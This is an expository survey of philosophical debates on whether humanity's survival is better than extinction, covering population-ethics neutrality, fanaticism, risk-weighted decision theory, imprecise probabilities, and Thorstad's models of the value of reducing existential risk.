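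Another response is to deny that B and C are equally good, on the grounds that they contain different people. This means rejecting what *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* calls Anonymity, the principle that who in particular has a given level of welfare makes no difference to which outcome is better. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* illustrates the problem with this response. Suppose we can create either a healthy person with a welfare of 100 or a different, unhealthy person with a welfare of 1. If we can't compare outcomes in which different people exist, we can't say that creating the healthy person is better. Some philosophers avoid this problem by treating the two possible people as counterparts, but then Person 4 in B can be the counterpart of Person 2 in C, so B and C are still equally good.

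Michael St Jules, another guest at the symposium, would make the ranking depend on which outcomes are available. B might then be better than A when those are the only two possibilities, even if adding C and D changed the ranking. Mogensen objects that the four outcomes need not be anyone's options, since they could come about by chance. St Jules answered that he might rank them the same way whether or not anyone was choosing. This is consistent, but it means whether survival is better than extinction could depend on which other futures we include in the comparison. St Jules also called the example "pretty compelling" evidence against there being such a thing as "the good" at all. Lukas Gloor, who joined the discussion, likewise denied that D is better than C in any absolute sense. If the people in C already exist, he would favour changing C into D, but someone planning a population from nothing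 could defensibly choose either. Gloor and St Jules can escape the argument in this way, but they have to give up a single ranking of outcomes, and Mogensen's question has no answer without one.

Mogensen is much more sympathetic to views that apply neutrality to our obligations rather than to the value of outcomes. These views typically don't require us to create people just because their lives would be good, and Thornley sorts them by what they permit. "Very hard" views forbid creating good lives if any bad ones would be created too, so they would forbid creating the 100 lives. "Hard" views allow good lives to make up for bad ones, but not for harm to people who exist anyway. "Soft" views allow both if the new lives are good enough, and Thornley counts a 2019 proposal of Mogensen's among them. On a soft view, the present generation may make sacrifices so that humanity continues, but it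 has no duty to make them for the sake of the good lives to come.

Limiting neutrality to obligations keeps much of its appeal, such as the thought that couples have no duty to have happy children. It also avoids the argument from the four outcomes, since B can be better than A even if nobody is obliged to bring B about. But it gives no reason to deny that the 100 lives would make the world better. Someone who accepts this limited version can also accept the total view's score of +800 and still hold that no one has a duty to create those lives.

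## How should uncertainty about the future affect the case for preventing extinction?

Someone who accepts the total view's score of +800 for the 100 future lives still doesn't know which lives people will live. Mogensen calls humanity's survival "a kind of gamble", and in the last part of his survey he considers how to value that gamble, even if we know how good each possible future would be.

In a simple example, survival has a value of +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise, while extinction has a value of 0. The expected value of survival is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20, so survival is better judged by expected value. But that standard is open to dispute, and some alternatives rank extinction above survival in this case.

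### Tiny chances of enormous gains

With Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, a project that lowers the probability of extinction by only one in 10<sup>10</sup> has an expected gain of a million lives. Anyone who ranks options by expected total welfare should therefore prefer the project to saving 900,000 people for certain, even though the project will almost surely achieve nothing.

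Critics call this fanatical. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defines fanaticism as the view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, that probability of getting some larger finite good is better than getting the first good for sure. The view is hard to avoid because a series of sensible trades leads to it. It seems better to save ten times as many people if the chance of success falls by only 1%. But after about 2,300 such trades, the chance of success has fallen from certainty to less than one in 10<sup>10</sup>. Kowalczyk defends a form of fanaticism limited to rescues, but allows that our reluctance to act on it may often be warranted.

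One reply is that utility, the measure of how strongly a person prefers an outcome, should have an upper bound. Mogensen argues for this bound on different grounds. A gamble could create two good lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one life to the expected number, making it infinite, so someone whose utility rises in proportion to the number of lives would prefer the gamble to any of its possible outcomes. The usual axioms of decision theory, extended to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, rule this out by requiring bounded utility. Moral value seems to have no upper bound, since there could always be more happy people, so a rational person's utility can't rise in proportion to moral value.

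A bound on utility can make a great difference. If the utility of *N* good lives is *N*/(*N* + 10<sup>10</sup>), which never reaches 1, then a one-in-10<sup>10</sup> chance of 10<sup>16</sup> lives is worth about as much as saving one person. But this assumes that we start from an empty world. If there are 10<sup>12</sup> good lives anyway, the same chance is worth about 100 people, because saving one more person now adds so little utility.

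Mogensen considers an S-shaped utility curve that levels off at both ends, which makes people cautious if the world as a whole is good and eager to gamble if it is bad. To decide how much risk to take with humanity, they would have to estimate how much happiness and suffering there is on other planets. He finds bounded utility a serious challenge to ranking options by expected moral value, but adds that the curve might be so close to straight that we could ignore its curvature in practice, even for human extinction. The axioms don't determine where the curve bends, so they don't determine whether the one-in-10<sup>10</sup> project is worth funding.

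### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

People can also be cautious even when every unit of value counts the same. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the last. She is sure to see 49 new species at one nature reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second reserve has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

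The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits this choice. Start with the value of the worst outcome, then add each step up from it, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well and *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is simply the expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>, the worse outcomes get extra weight, and the value of survival in our example is

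−100 + 0.6<sup>2</sup> × 200 = −28.

Extinction is certain to have a value of 0, so it now ranks higher than survival. Survival would rank higher only if the chance of a good future were above 71%.

Pettigrew applies the theory to four possible futures, measuring value in years of extremely happy life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 |
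| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10<sup>11</sup> | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or one that raises it by the same amount by working towards a peaceful end. The first charity adds about a billion happy years in expectation. But suppose the donor is moderately risk-averse, with *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.5</sup>. The chance of the long happy future then counts as about 1 in 32 million, and the chance of the long miserable one as about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, so the donor should support the charity that hastens extinction.

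Pettigrew argues that this may hold even for donors who aren't risk-averse. Suppose a climber is leading a group roped together, so that if she falls, they all fall. She can't consult the others, but she knows that three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because we should give extra weight to the more cautious people when our choices could harm others. Many future people will presumably be cautious, so we should be cautious on their behalf. He doesn't endorse hastening extinction, and expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the moral theory that leads to it.

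### Whose attitude to risk?

The step from the climbers to future generations is weak. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024), a reply to Buchak and Pettigrew, argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means giving them gambles they would prefer, which is different from being cautious about everyone's total welfare. Mogensen's survey illustrates the difference with a 100-ticket lottery that determines the welfare of two people who both have *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>.

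| Ticket drawn | Option A: Afryea, Beom-seok | Option B: Afryea, Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 90–99 | 5, 2 | 2, 5 |
| 100 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Under Buchak's rule, Afryea values A at 1.99 and B at 2, and Beom-seok values A at 0.02 and B at 0.05, so both prefer B. If everyone in A gets a tiny bit more welfare, both still prefer B, even though A then contains more total welfare whichever ticket comes up. So if respect for their attitudes requires us to choose B, it can't be because B has better results. Mogensen sets this kind of respect aside because he is asking only which outcomes are better.

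A further problem arises when a choice affects who exists. A person who will exist in only some possible futures has no level of welfare in the others, so we can't calculate what the gamble is worth to that person. Almost everyone in the far future is in this position.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that our choices can also determine people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties. That child would be equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up cautious. Or she can wait until her settled thirties and have a different child, who would certainly be merely satisfied and would grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude favours having waited, and the risk-loving child's favours not having waited, so whichever she chooses, she should have chosen the other. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh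 also explain the climbing case more simply, by saying that the leader should turn back because she shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent.

### Is extinction the safe option?

These objections don't affect someone who is personally risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that such a person has better ways to prevent a miserable future, such as working against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. People are unlikely to stop having children voluntarily, so attempts to hasten extinction would probably involve war, engineered diseases or reckless technology, which could make a long miserable future more likely. Pettigrew had already found that his result became fragile if both charities spent some of their money on improving the futures in which humanity survives. With *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.5</sup>, the charity that protects humanity soon came out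 ahead, although somewhat more risk-averse donors still favoured the other one.

This is a good reply to a donor, but it doesn't show that survival is better than a painless extinction that simply happens. Mogensen's more relevant reply to that question is that extinction is itself a gamble. Animals would live on, and if misaligned artificial intelligence wiped us out, it might shape our part of the universe in ways harder to predict than our own behaviour. On Buchak's theory, the value of a choice also depends on uncertainty about everything else that exists, including things the choice can't affect.

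In the first example, suppose that the rest of the universe is worth −1,000, 0 or +1,000, each with equal probability. With *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>, the total is about −444 if humanity dies out and −440 if it survives, so survival is now better. Extinction no longer guarantees a neutral result, and the uncertainty about Earth's future is small compared with the uncertainty about the rest of the universe. Mogensen adds a similar background to Pettigrew's four futures, with a 20% chance that the rest of the universe is worth −10<sup>25</sup> and a 20% chance that it is worth +10<sup>25</sup>. Survival is then better even for extremely risk-averse people, with exponents as high as 21 instead of 1.5.

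He calls those background figures very crude, and the result depends on them. With probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% in the smaller example, extinction stays ahead by about one point, compared with 28 points without any background. So even with these figures, the background removes most of the case for extinction.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also raise a doubt about Buchak's theory. Suppose civilisations here and on another planet will all become utopias (+100) with probability 0.7 or all become dystopias (−100) with probability 0.3. With *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>, neither planet's gamble is worth taking. Humanity can die out now, or it can wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet, then die out either way. Dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. So under the theory, humanity should not wait for the chance to prevent a gamble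 that is not worth taking, because the new middle outcome takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

### Uncertainty about the theories themselves

Nobody can be sure which theory of value is correct. Mogensen considers the proposal that we should average the values the theories assign, weighting each theory by our confidence in it. Someone who is 60% confident in the total view and 40% confident in a critical level of 5 would then act much like someone who believes in a critical level of 2. The 100 lives would score +600, compared with +800 on the total view.

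He thinks such averaging tends to make people more pessimistic about survival, because the plausible theories lean that way. Some hold that inequality is bad in itself and others that it is neutral, but he knows of no plausible theory on which it is good. Likewise, apart from the average view, he knows of no plausible theory with a critical level below zero.

The average view might restore some balance, because it can favour adding people whom a critical-level view would count as a loss. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argue that the average view loses this influence in large populations. One more life hardly changes the average of a trillion lives, but it adds the same amount to a total whatever the population's size, so the additive theories should dominate. Mogensen replies that this depends on how we compare the theories' units. One method rescales them for every choice so that each theory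 has equal influence, which prevents either from dominating.

The same averaging applies to attitudes to risk. Some philosophers say we must be cautious on behalf of future people, and Mogensen knows of none who says we must be reckless. A person who gives 20% credence to a duty to use *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup> and 80% to ordinary expected value would give survival in our example a score of 0.2 × (−28) + 0.8 × 20 = +10.4. But he argues that we can ignore caution if it is only permitted, not required. Both theories allow ordinary expected value and only one allows extra caution, so a person unsure between them has nothing to gain by being cautious. He notes that this argument fails if people who are already risk-averse are required to act on that attitude.

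### When no single probability is justified

So far we have assumed that the chance of a good future is exactly 0.6, and the survey likewise assumes that a single set of probabilities can represent a rational person's uncertainty. That is a demanding assumption about the next million years. A person with imprecise credences uses many probability functions at once. If the chance of a good future ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 across those functions, the expected value of survival ranges from −20 to +40.

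The maximality rule permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on all of these probability functions. Survival is better if the chance of a good future is above 0.5, and extinction is better if it is below, so neither is better on all of them and the rule permits both. That doesn't mean they are equally good. If survival were 10 points better in every case, the range would be −10 to +50, and the rule would still permit either choice.

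Mogensen explored the same problem for charity in an earlier paper, "Maximal Cluelessness". Even a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria has effects throughout the future. The evidence is consistent with some probability functions on which the bad effects are large enough to make the charity worse in expectation than an alternative, so maximality doesn't require us to prefer the charity.

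Mogensen later wrote on the EA Forum that he was inclined to reject this conclusion. He still thought that we can't exclude the pessimistic functions, but suspected that maximality gives them too much influence. One remedy would be to choose the option that most of the functions favour. If we weight the range from 0.4 to 0.7 evenly, two-thirds of the functions favour survival. But we would need a way to decide how much weight each part of the range should have, which is close to asking for the precise probabilities that we lacked. Mogensen examined rules of this kind in a paper with David Thorstad, and reported that the two of them were not especially convinced by such rules.

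### What is a safer century worth?

Even someone who accepts precise probabilities and expected value may have overestimated the benefit of preventing extinction. Bostrom's figure assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction has to stay below about two in a million per century. However, many people who want to prioritise preventing extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

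In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what follows if the risk stays the same. Let *r* now stand for the probability of extinction in each century, and *v* for the value of each century that humanity survives. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Suppose this century's risk falls by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, while the risk in later centuries stays the same. Every term in the sum has this century's chance of survival as a factor exactly once, so the total becomes *v*(1 − (1 − *f*)*r*)/*r*. This is *fv* more than the original value.

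If the risk is 20%, for example, the future is worth 4*v*, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises that to 4.1*v*. If the risk is 0.2%, the future is worth 499*v*, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth still adds only 0.1*v*. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is worth less in expectation, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value.

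Preventing extinction could still be worth a great deal. With ten billion people alive, a century contains a trillion years of life, so cutting the risk by a thousandth would be worth a billion years. But cutting it by a trillionth would be worth only one year, and lifting a few people out of poverty might do more good.

The result changes if later centuries are much better than this one, or much safer. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% thereafter. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16*v*. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the figure falls to 0.4*v*, because humanity will probably not reach safety anyway. Pessimists about present risk therefore need to believe that the danger will soon pass. *High risk, low reward* questions several reasons for believing this. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but not obviously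 from engineered diseases or hostile AI. The paper doesn't assess the suggestion that AI could end the danger by giving one authority control over all such risks. This is a considerable gap, because that is one of the main ways the future might become much safer.

### Survival or better values?

People who want to help the far future can also try to improve how it goes if humanity survives. In March 2025, at the EA Forum symposium that Tremlett announced, Mogensen argued that preventing extinction has an advantage as a goal because extinction is permanent. He thought it unlikely that anything like human technological culture would evolve again after an engineered pandemic killed us. Survival would also last if humanity got through a short dangerous period. Changes to values and institutions, by contrast, may fade over time. The exception would be "lock-in", an event that fixes them indefinitely.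 Mogensen asked whether the case for working on better futures depends on thinking that lock-in is likely soon.

The philosopher Will MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Lock-in could happen if advanced AI enforced a set of institutions forever, perhaps under rulers it had made immortal, or if whoever settled a star system could always defend it. Smaller changes, such as early decisions about the rights of digital minds, could matter by influencing what gets locked in. MacAskill also argued that work on better futures would stay more neglected than work on preventing extinction. By the US government's valuation of a life, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all, whereas hardly anyone would pay much to improve the distant future. Others in the discussion doubted that a valuation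 meant for small risks could be used to estimate what people would pay to avoid extinction.

Mogensen replied that his gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he hadn't thought about it much and a lot depended on what counts as lock-in. Neither gave a detailed estimate.

In Thorstad's model, the value of improving the future depends heavily on how long the improvement lasts. If the risk of extinction is 20% in each of the first two centuries and 0.1% per century thereafter, the future is worth about 641*v*. Making every century that humanity survives 1% better would be worth 6.4*v*, compared with 16*v* for cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the improvement lasted only one century, it would be worth less than 0.01*v*.
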